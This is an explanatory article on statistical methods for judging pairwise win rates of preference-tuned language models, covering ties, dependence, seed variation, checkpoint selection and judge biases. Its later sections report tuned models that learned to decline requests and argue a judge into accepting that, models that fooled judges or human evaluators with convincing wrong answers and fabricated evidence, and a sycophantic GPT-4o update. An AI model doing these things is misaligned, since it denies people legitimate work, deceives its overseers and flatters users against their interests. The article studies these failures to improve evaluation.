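Bonett–Price is also more practical for preference data. The Bayesian method requires separate counts of how often both models were right and how often both were wrong, and a plain count of ties combines the two.

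In Arawjo's simulations, the exact sign test was more conservative than the mid-p version. It gave a false positive 1.0% of the time on average, compared with 1.9% for mid-p, and detected real differences 28% of the time, compared with 33%. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, though the exact test's false-positive rate can never exceed 5%.

### A real case: 18 wins, 2 losses and 4 ties

Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, tried to make a 0.6-billion-parameter model write Chinese that sounds less like AI. After several failed approaches, Qian ran DPO on 89 preference pairs, which took four and a half minutes. In a comparison with the model before DPO, the tuned model had 18 wins, 2 losses and 4 ties. The intervals below follow from those counts:

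| Summary number | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive win rate | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Win share | 75% | 55% to 88% |
| Tie-adjusted win rate | 83% | 68% to 94% |
| Net win rate | +67 points | +35 to +88 points |

The sign test gives a p-value of .0004. If the 24 comparisons were independent, there would be little doubt that the judge prefers the tuned model, but the model's true decisive win rate could be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

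Qian's bootstrap interval for the tie-adjusted rate is 71% to 94%. Its lower end is about three points higher than the one in the table. An earlier version of the paper put the Wilson interval for the decisive win rate, 70% to 97%, beside the tie-adjusted rate of 83%, which is an easy mistake to make when both numbers are called a "win rate". Qian corrected this in a footnote.

Two separate instances of a single language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, judged each pair with the answers in opposite orders, and Qian counted a disagreement as a tie. This guards against position bias, but the two instances are likely to share most other biases. GLM-5.3-Flash had also labelled the training pairs, so the evaluation shows how well the tuned model learned this judge's preferences.

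Before the evaluation, the judge had to pass a check on pairs with known answers, and it got 16 out of 16 right. The Wilson interval starts at 81%, so the judge could still make a fair number of errors even on easy pairs.

The 24 comparisons also come from only eight prompts.

### Comparisons that are not independent

Every interval and test above assumes that the comparisons are independent. Related comparisons carry less information than the same number of independent ones. For example, three judges who read the same two answers see the same mistakes. Several answers to one prompt all depend on whether tuning helped with that kind of request. Paraphrased prompts, or prompts written from one template, tend to favour the same version.

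The design effect measures the loss. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, credits it to the statistician Leslie Kish, whose book on survey sampling appeared in 1965:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of verdicts in each group and ρ is the correlation between verdicts in the same group. Dividing the total number of verdicts by the design effect gives the number of independent verdicts that would be equally informative. If three judges each assess the same 100 answer pairs and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2, and the 300 verdicts are as informative as 150 independent ones.

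The loss of effective sample size can also be small. Fleiss' kappa is a rough estimate of ρ, and Sencar and colleagues' assessors had a kappa of .183 when they compared SFT-Only with the Baseline. With three assessors, the design effect is 1.37, so their 450 judgments were equivalent to about 330 independent ones. For SFT+DPO against SFT-Only, kappa was .036, and 450 judgments were equivalent to about 420. The formula accounts for assessors judging the same answer pairs, but not for the same three people making all the judgments.

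Related prompts can be a much bigger problem. Qiu drew sets of 100 problems from a mathematics benchmark in which each problem is a variant of a template. Across sets, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each set used 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when each set used ten variants of each of ten templates. An ordinary 95% interval had about the same width in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. The correlation between variants of the same template was about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. A developer who generates test prompts by varying a few examples could have the same problem.

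#### Analysing by prompt

The simplest remedy is to average each prompt's scores of +1, 0 and −1 into one score and treat the number of prompts as the sample size. If the prompts are related, the evaluator can average by template or topic instead.

The alternative is a clustered standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for comparing two models on related questions. For N comparisons with scores d and an average score d̄,

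standard error = (1/N) √(Σ over groups of [Σ within the group of (d − d̄)]²)

The formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them, so groups that consistently favour one version increase the standard error. If every group has one member, the result is almost the same as the ordinary standard error. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage of text, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the ordinary one. *evalci* (2026) describes a model-comparison package that includes this correction because treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small.

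Sampling several answers per prompt is worthwhile, but with diminishing returns. It reduces the noise from the choice of answer but not the noise from the choice of prompts, while adding new prompts reduces both. In an example from Miller, two answers per question reduce the variance of a model's score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

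Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, clustered standard errors were still too small when there was little data, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage. Qiu tried a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. Its coverage was 85% with ten templates. On a coding benchmark, it was 53% when all the tasks came from two software projects and zero when they came from one, because a single group contains no information about how much groups differ. Qiu then estimated ρ from earlier results and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for a model's accuracy on a single attempt.

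#### The eight prompts in Qian's evaluation

Qian reports only totals, not results by prompt. If each prompt supplied three of the 24 comparisons, the totals imply that the tuned model had more wins than losses on at least six of the eight prompts. A sign test that counts prompts instead of comparisons would then give a p-value between .008, if all eight prompts favoured the tuned model, and .29, if six did and two favoured the earlier version.

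The upper figure is too pessimistic, because the sign test ignores the size of the lead on each prompt. A t-test on the eight prompt averages includes it and gives a p-value of at most about .02 for any arrangement that fits the totals. The t-test is only approximate with eight skewed averages, but the improvement is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because the lower end of the 95% interval for the tie-adjusted win rate could be anywhere from 56% to 73%, depending on the arrangement.

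All eight prompts also asked for Chinese essays of about 300 characters, so no statistical method can extend the result to other kinds of requests.

### One training run

Preference tuning involves chance, for example in the order of the training examples, so repeating it with another random seed produces a somewhat different model. Judging more prompts measures one checkpoint more precisely, but even a very large evaluation does not show how a checkpoint trained with another seed would have done.

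This matters for any claim that a method or dataset improves models, because that claim concerns the other checkpoints the same training could have produced. A developer who only wants to know whether to release the checkpoint they tested does not need to consider it.

Scores can vary widely between seeds. *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, includes two runs of KTO, a preference-tuning method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. Both runs started from the same SFT model and used the same data, but they scored 35.0% and 41.5% on one set of 200 questions. On another set, which required longer answers, both scored 14.5%. Two runs of SimPO, another method, both scored 57.2% overall but differed by up to two points on individual sets.

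*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports win rates against a fixed opponent over three seeds. SimPO averaged 33.8% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the paper's method averaged 38.2% with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap of 4.4 points is large compared with the variation between seeds. A 2-point gap between single runs would have meant little, because if two methods each have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 2 points from training alone. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

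DPO may be less sensitive to the seed than some other methods. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five training procedures with three seeds and found that DPO generally reduced variation between seeds. It suggests that GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, varied more because it samples new answers during training. The experiment measured how much models agreed with political positions, so the finding may not apply to win rates.

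*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) is a good example of how to report results across seeds. It trained a model to describe its own internal states, ran SFT and DPO with five seeds, and calculated DPO's gain over SFT separately for each seed, which removes the variation that the SFT and DPO models share. One quality score rose by 0.089 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.010 between seeds. Few developers can afford five runs of a large model, but even a second run would reveal a result that depends heavily on the seed.

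### Picking the best of several checkpoints

Developers usually save many checkpoints during training and keep the one with the highest win rate. That win rate tends to be too high, because it probably reflects chance as well as the checkpoint's quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints, none of them better than the earlier version, on 100 decisive comparisons each. Each observed win rate has a standard deviation of 5 points around 50%. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed results lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best checkpoint is expected to show about 58%:

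| Checkpoints tested | Expected win rate of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 16 | 59% |

A sign test on the best checkpoint is also misleading. A checkpoint that is no better than the earlier version has about a 2% chance of winning 61 or more comparisons, which is enough for a p-value below .05. With ten such checkpoints, the chance that at least one does so is about 16%.

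In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because checkpoints from one run write similar answers and face the same opponent on the same prompts. Some of the luck is therefore shared and does not affect which checkpoint comes first. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) found that 44% to 60% of the noise variance was specific to each candidate for models that rewrite their own instructions. If the same were true of the ten checkpoints, the best would be expected to show a win rate of 55% to 56%.

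When checkpoints differ, only part of the winner's lead over the average checkpoint is real. If true win rates have a standard deviation of s and the independent measurement error has a standard deviation of e, the expected real share of the lead is s² / (s² + e²). With s = 3 points and e = 5, that share is 26%. The top scorer among ten checkpoints would then have an expected measured lead of 9 points, of which only 2.4 would be real.

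Reusing a small test set to choose between versions inflates the winner's score. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, a model repeatedly proposed four new versions of its instructions and kept the best if it beat the current one. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate questions. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Public leaderboards have the same problem on a smaller scale. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that selection inflated the top score by more than one percentage point on 7 of 14 benchmarks.

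Testing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts removes the selection bias on average, but not the ordinary sampling error. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh items gave an unbiased estimate of the improvement, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. If the developer then picks another checkpoint because the new result was disappointing, the fresh prompts have become part of the selection, and the final figure needs another set of prompts.

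A fresh test set corrects the reported win rate but does not improve the chosen checkpoint. Hu and Tang also tried choosing a candidate on half of the test items and accepting it only if it won on the other half. Over whole runs, this did not produce better instructions than keeping the candidate with the highest score.

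## Does the judge's preference track real improvement?

A win rate measures how often the judge prefers the tuned model's answers, and the judge can prefer them for reasons other than quality. Collecting more comparisons reduces random error but does not correct a consistent bias towards one version.

Suppose two versions are equally good, so each writes the better answer to half of the prompts. Judge A picks the worse answer 10% of the time, regardless of which version wrote it. Its errors cancel out, and the tuned model's win rate is 50%. Judge B is always right when the tuned model's answer is better, but wrong on 20% of the prompts where the earlier version's answer is better. Judge B is also right on 90% of all prompts, but it gives the tuned model a win rate of 60%.

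An evaluator who uses judge B will find a significant improvement about half the time with 100 comparisons and almost always with 1,000, so the larger evaluation is more likely to reach the wrong conclusion. Judge A's errors do less harm, but they move the measured win rate towards 50%, so a true win rate of 60% would appear as 58%.

Bias is a bigger problem when comparing two versions of one model than when comparing unrelated models, because the real difference is usually smaller and a bias of a few points can outweigh it. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that language-model judges can rank models much as Chatbot Arena voters do, but that this agreement declines sharply when the models perform similarly. The paper gives checkpoints tuned from one pretrained model as an example.

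Preference tuning strengthens whatever features the training judgments rewarded. If the labelers overrated long answers, tuning makes the model's answers longer, and a judge with the same bias counts the extra length as an improvement. This bias tends to favor the tuned model, whereas in a comparison between unrelated models it could favor either one.

### Position

Position bias is the exception, because a model cannot learn to have its answer shown first. Randomizing or swapping the order keeps the bias from favouring either version. The bias can affect training only if labelers saw one kind of answer, such as the newer model's, first more often.

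Position bias still makes some of a judge's verdicts unusable. When Qian had a language-model judge label training pairs with the answers in both orders, the two verdicts agreed on only 79.5% to 83.3% of pairs. Position probably decides more verdicts between two versions of a model than between unrelated models, because the answers are closer in quality.

### Length

Language-model judges often favour longer answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, tests this by pairing an answer with a wordier version that is no better. It shows each pair in both orders to control for position bias and counts how often the judge prefers the concise answer.

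The preference can also run the other way. Qian's judge chose the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs on which its two verdicts agreed, and DPO on those pairs made the model's essays much shorter. The prompts asked for about 300 characters:

| Model | Median length in characters |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 237 |
| DPO on 89 pairs | 151 |
| DPO on 240 pairs | 75 |
| DPO on 90 pairs with nearly equal lengths | 121 |
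| DPO on 240 pairs, with an added SFT term | 156 |

The model learned to write shorter essays even from pairs in which the two answers differed by at most 30 characters. Qian attributes this to the judge's preference for a colloquial style, which tends to be brief. The SFT term added in the last row rewards the model for giving the preferred answers a high probability, which keeps its essays closer to them in length. The model trained with this term had a win rate of 77% against the model before DPO. With a larger weight on the term, the essays lost the style that the judge had preferred.

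Qian rejected the 75-character model because it failed a length check set in advance, so no judge compared it with the earlier version. Any developer can run this check by comparing the distribution of answer lengths before and after tuning. Recalculating the win rate on answer pairs of similar length is also useful. For the model trained on 89 pairs, this lowered the win rate from 83% to about 76%, though with so few comparisons the drop could be due to chance.

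### Length-controlled win rates

A more systematic correction came from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its opponent's. The method has four steps:

1. Record the judge's preference on each prompt, together with the lengths of both answers.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the preference from three terms:

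   log-odds of a win = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + prompt term

3. Set the length term to zero and keep the other two.
4. Convert the remaining log-odds for each prompt into a probability, and average the probabilities.

The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's preference depends on length. The tanh function levels off, so the tenth extra paragraph affects the preference less than the first. The prompt term accounts for some prompts being harder than others for the opponent. Dubois and colleagues estimated this term from more than 120 models that had answered the same 805 prompts. A developer with only two models can leave it out, but the result will be less precise.

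For example, suppose the model term is 0.2, the length coefficient φ is 0.6, and the tuned model's answers are all one standard deviation longer. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the log-odds are 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.66, which gives a win rate of 66%. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0.2, which gives a length-controlled win rate of 55%.

To test the method, the researchers told models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. These are the results for a GPT-4 Turbo model, with its own ordinary answers as the opponent:

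| Instruction | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

Length control also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, which would be expected if their training had exploited the judge's preference for longer answers. But length control doesn't fully remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied one tuned model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29% just by asking for answers of different lengths.

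The main objection to adjusting for length is that length can be part of the improvement, as Sencar and colleagues argued about their models' longer answers. If tuning teaches a model to mention a drug interaction that the earlier version left out, the answer becomes longer and better. The regression cannot distinguish this from padding and may remove credit for both. Agreement with Chatbot Arena doesn't resolve the objection, because Arena voters may also prefer longer answers.

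Adjusting the win rate for length becomes unreliable when the tuned model's answers are longer on almost every prompt. Few pairs of answers are then equal in length, so the adjusted win rate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the length effect. A better test is to ask the earlier version for answers as long as the tuned model's and run the comparison again. If the tuned model still wins, length alone cannot explain its advantage.

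### Self-preference

Many language models, but not all, rate their own answers more highly than other judges do. On Arena-Hard, *UDA* (2025) found that this difference ranged from −38% to +90% across judges.

A model may rate its own answers highly because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges' verdicts with a set of reference judgments and found that this may be true of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Larger models showed less self-preference than smaller ones, and post-training did not increase it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that bias is similarly hard to separate from quality when judges favour models from their own family.

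If the judge belongs to the same family as both versions, its bias toward outputs like its own should largely cancel out, because it favors both. The bias matters when tuning has moved the new version closer to the judge's style, which is likely if the judge supplied the training data.

### Judges that supplied the training data

Developers often use the same language model to produce preference data and to score the tuned model, as Qian did, so the judge may favor responses that match the preferences it supplied.

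In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge's preference tracks real improvement by comparing win rates under the judge that supplied the training data with win rates under another judge. For their DPO experiment, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on human-written answers and had it write two answers to each training prompt. GPT-4o's choices between the answers were used to train one copy of the model, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's choices were used to train another. After DPO, both judges compared the two copies' answers to new prompts.

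Their leakage score is the amount by which a copy's win rate under its own judge exceeds the average of its win rates under both judges, as a percentage of that average. They then average this figure over the two copies. If each copy wins 60% of the time under its own judge and 40% under the other, the score is 20%. They also measured leakage for SFT, with these results:

| What the model learned from | Leakage score |
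|---|---|
| SFT on the judge's own answers | 23.6% |
| SFT on answers from a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| SFT on answers from a close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| SFT on answers from a more distant relative | 2.8% |
| DPO on the judge's choices between two answers | 5.2% |

For two equally good copies, a score of 23.6% corresponds to win rates of about 62% under one judge and 38% under the other, while a score of 5.2% corresponds to 53% and 47%. Training on a judge's choices therefore seems to pass on much less of its preferences than training on its writing. If the judge writes the preferred answers, leakage will probably be higher than the DPO figure.

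The DPO result is weak evidence of leakage. When the researchers put examples in the prompt without training the model, the score was −2.7%, so chance may move it by a few points. The score also can't detect preferences that both judges share, so the near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could mean either that there was no leakage or that they preferred the same things.

#### Formatting and style

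Much of the leakage seems to come from headings, bullet points and tone. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove one kind of cue at a time while keeping the content. For the models trained on GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. Some of the fall may come from the rewriting, which makes both models' answers sound more alike.

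The judges could not reliably recognise answers from the models they had taught, but a small classifier was 82% accurate at identifying which of three teachers a model had learned from. Asking a judge whether it recognises an answer is therefore a poor test for this bias.

As with length, preference tuning can teach formatting that the judge overrates, though some formatting does make an answer easier to use. Removing the markup from both versions' answers and judging them again shows how much of the win rate depends on the formatting.

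#### How far leakage could move a win rate

Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on pairs that included an answer from a related model, one trained on GPT-4's output. They measured how often GPT-4 chose the related model when people preferred the other, minus how often it made the opposite error. The difference was 17.8 percentage points, close to judge B's 20 points in the opening example. If the two models were equally good, a bias of that size would give the related one a win rate of about 59%.

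Prompting the judge to avoid the bias did not reduce the difference, which rose slightly to 18.3 points. An adjustment fitted on separate examples reduced it to 7.3 points.

### Checking with a second judge

Scoring the same answers with a judge the model wasn't trained against can show whether the model has learned the training judge's tastes. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used small judges to train models by reinforcement learning, then scored the models with gpt-oss-120b, the larger model that had labeled the small judges' training data. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, the models' scores from the training judge kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall.

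A second judge can also make the same mistake as the first. When the small judges reasoned before judging, the tuned models scored highly with gpt-oss-120b too. The researchers read the answers and found that the models had learned to decline requests and persuade the judge that declining was right. One of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training.

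*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a similar result by Zhou, who trained models on school mathematics problems using a judge without access to the correct answers. The judge accepted a growing share of the models' answers while their accuracy stayed flat, and judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers.

Many gains remain when a different judge scores the answers. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) first used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to score several tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, then had GPT-4.1 score the same answers. The paper's training method still came first on all four benchmarks under GPT-4.1. A quirk of one judge is therefore unlikely to explain the method's lead, but the creative-writing result shows why someone should still read a sample of the answers.

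### Human approval without correctness

Human evaluators can be misled too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF made answers more convincing without making them more correct. They used programming problems and two-choice questions about long stories, all with known answers, so they could check the evaluators' verdicts.

Thirty-five hired evaluators judged the story answers, and 10 hired students judged the programs. For each task, they assessed the models' answers to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had written them. They had three minutes for a story answer and ten for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Two of the experiments used the story questions, each with a reward model trained on different data.

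| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last row covers only questions that both models got wrong. The tuned models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers about stories, and their faulty programs more often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators judged one answer at a time, so these figures are not win rates. But people who accept more of a model's wrong answers would probably also prefer those answers in a comparison.

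In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the training code and questioned how realistic it was. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it against the story. The code also cut short about a third of the programming prompts.

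A repeat of the general-reward experiment used the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. With the stories shortened again and the other changes kept, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The information missing from the shortened stories therefore explains much of the lack of improvement, though the original result may also have depended on the older model.

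Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study. Their work casts doubt on how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers, but not on the finding that evaluators with a few minutes per answer accepted many convincing errors. They also accept that training on user feedback has misled people in real products.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

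The best-known case of users preferring a worse model is an update to GPT-4o, which was then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

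Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which generally looked good, and an A/B test, in which the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests draw on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so thumbs ratings were a measure of success as well as a training signal. The same overlap arises when one language model labels the training pairs and scores the result.

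Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results. It released the update because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". An answer can please someone now and serve them badly later, which a comparison of single answers will not detect.

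OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to block a release over behaviour problems, such as deception or personality issues, even when the A/B results look good. It did not publish how large the users' preference was or how many users it tested, so we cannot tell from this case how far a win rate can diverge from quality. But a larger A/B test with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

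### Correcting a judge with human labels

When people's verdicts are trustworthy but too expensive to collect on every prompt, a small sample can correct a language-model judge. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, works as follows:

1. The language-model judge gives a verdict on all N comparisons.
2. People judge a random subset of n comparisons, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
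3. The evaluator estimates the judge's bias as its win rate on the subset minus the people's win rate on the same subset.
4. The evaluator subtracts this bias from the judge's win rate on all N comparisons.

In symbols, with a win scored as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0,

corrected win rate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ − (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − hᵢ)

where f is the judge's score, h is the human score, and the second sum covers only the subset. Arawjo, whose evalstats package applies such corrections, lists win rates as future work. The tie-adjusted win rate is an average of these scores, however, so the standard correction for an average applies.

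Suppose the judge prefers the tuned model in 62% of 1,000 comparisons, and people label 100 of them. On those 100, the judge prefers the tuned model in 63 and people prefer it in 55. They disagree on 20 comparisons, and the judge favours the tuned model in 14 of those. The estimated bias is 8 percentage points, so the corrected win rate is 62 − 8 = 54%.

| Method | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
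| Judge alone, 1,000 comparisons | 62% | 59% to 65% |
| Bias subtracted, judge's interval width kept | 54% | 51% to 57% |
| People alone, 100 comparisons | 55% | 45% to 65% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 54% | 45% to 63% |

The 100 labels give only a rough estimate of the bias. Subtracting that estimate as if it were exact gives an interval that seems to show an improvement but is too narrow. The interval in the last row accounts for the uncertainty in the estimate, and it includes 50%.

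A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less accurate:

corrected win rate = people's rate on the subset + λ × (judge's rate on all − judge's rate on the subset)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 gives the original method. In the example the best weight is about 0.62, which narrows the interval slightly, to between 46% and 62%. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

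effective labels = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores. In the example, ρ² is 0.36, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as about 147 human labels alone. Unlimited verdicts would raise that figure only to about 155, because the number of human labels limits how well the evaluator can estimate the judge's bias. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2.

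The evaluator must randomly choose which comparisons humans label, since labeling only interesting or easy cases would give a wrong estimate of the judge's bias. The evaluator also cannot include comparisons used to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would look more accurate on them than on the rest. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and provides no correction with fewer than 15.

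#### High agreement does not prevent false positives

Arawjo's simulations show that it is unsafe to analyse a judge's verdicts as if people had given them, even after checking that the judge agrees with people on a sample. Researchers often do this. For scores on a 1-to-5 scale, false positives were most common when agreement between the judge and people was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures, a range usually called "almost perfect". A likely reason is that low random error raises a judge's agreement with people but also makes its remaining bias more likely to produce a statistically significant result.

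For yes-or-no scores, which are closer to win-or-loss verdicts, higher agreement did reduce the risk of false positives. But a judge with a kappa of 0.81, close to Judge B's 0.80 in the opening example, could still produce them about 37% of the time.

Arawjo also gives an example in which six language models scored 860 real student essays on four topics. On a sample of the essays, the models' average scores agreed with human ratings with a kappa of 0.66. The models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = .0002), but scores from trained raters, who had scored every essay, did not (p = .47). After the models' scores were corrected with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = .31).

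A judge's bias can also hide an improvement. Arawjo simulated a case in which new instructions made a model's answers better but shorter, and the judge rewarded length. The judge scored the new answers 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale, although they were actually 1.5 points better. With 15 human labels per condition, the corrected estimate of the improvement was 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

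The correction can only bring the judge's results closer to those of the people who supplied the labels. If those people have three minutes per answer and miss the same errors as Wen and colleagues' evaluators, the corrected win rate won't reflect those errors either. It can therefore be better to spend the labeling budget on fewer comparisons, with enough time and expertise to check each answer, than on many quick ones.
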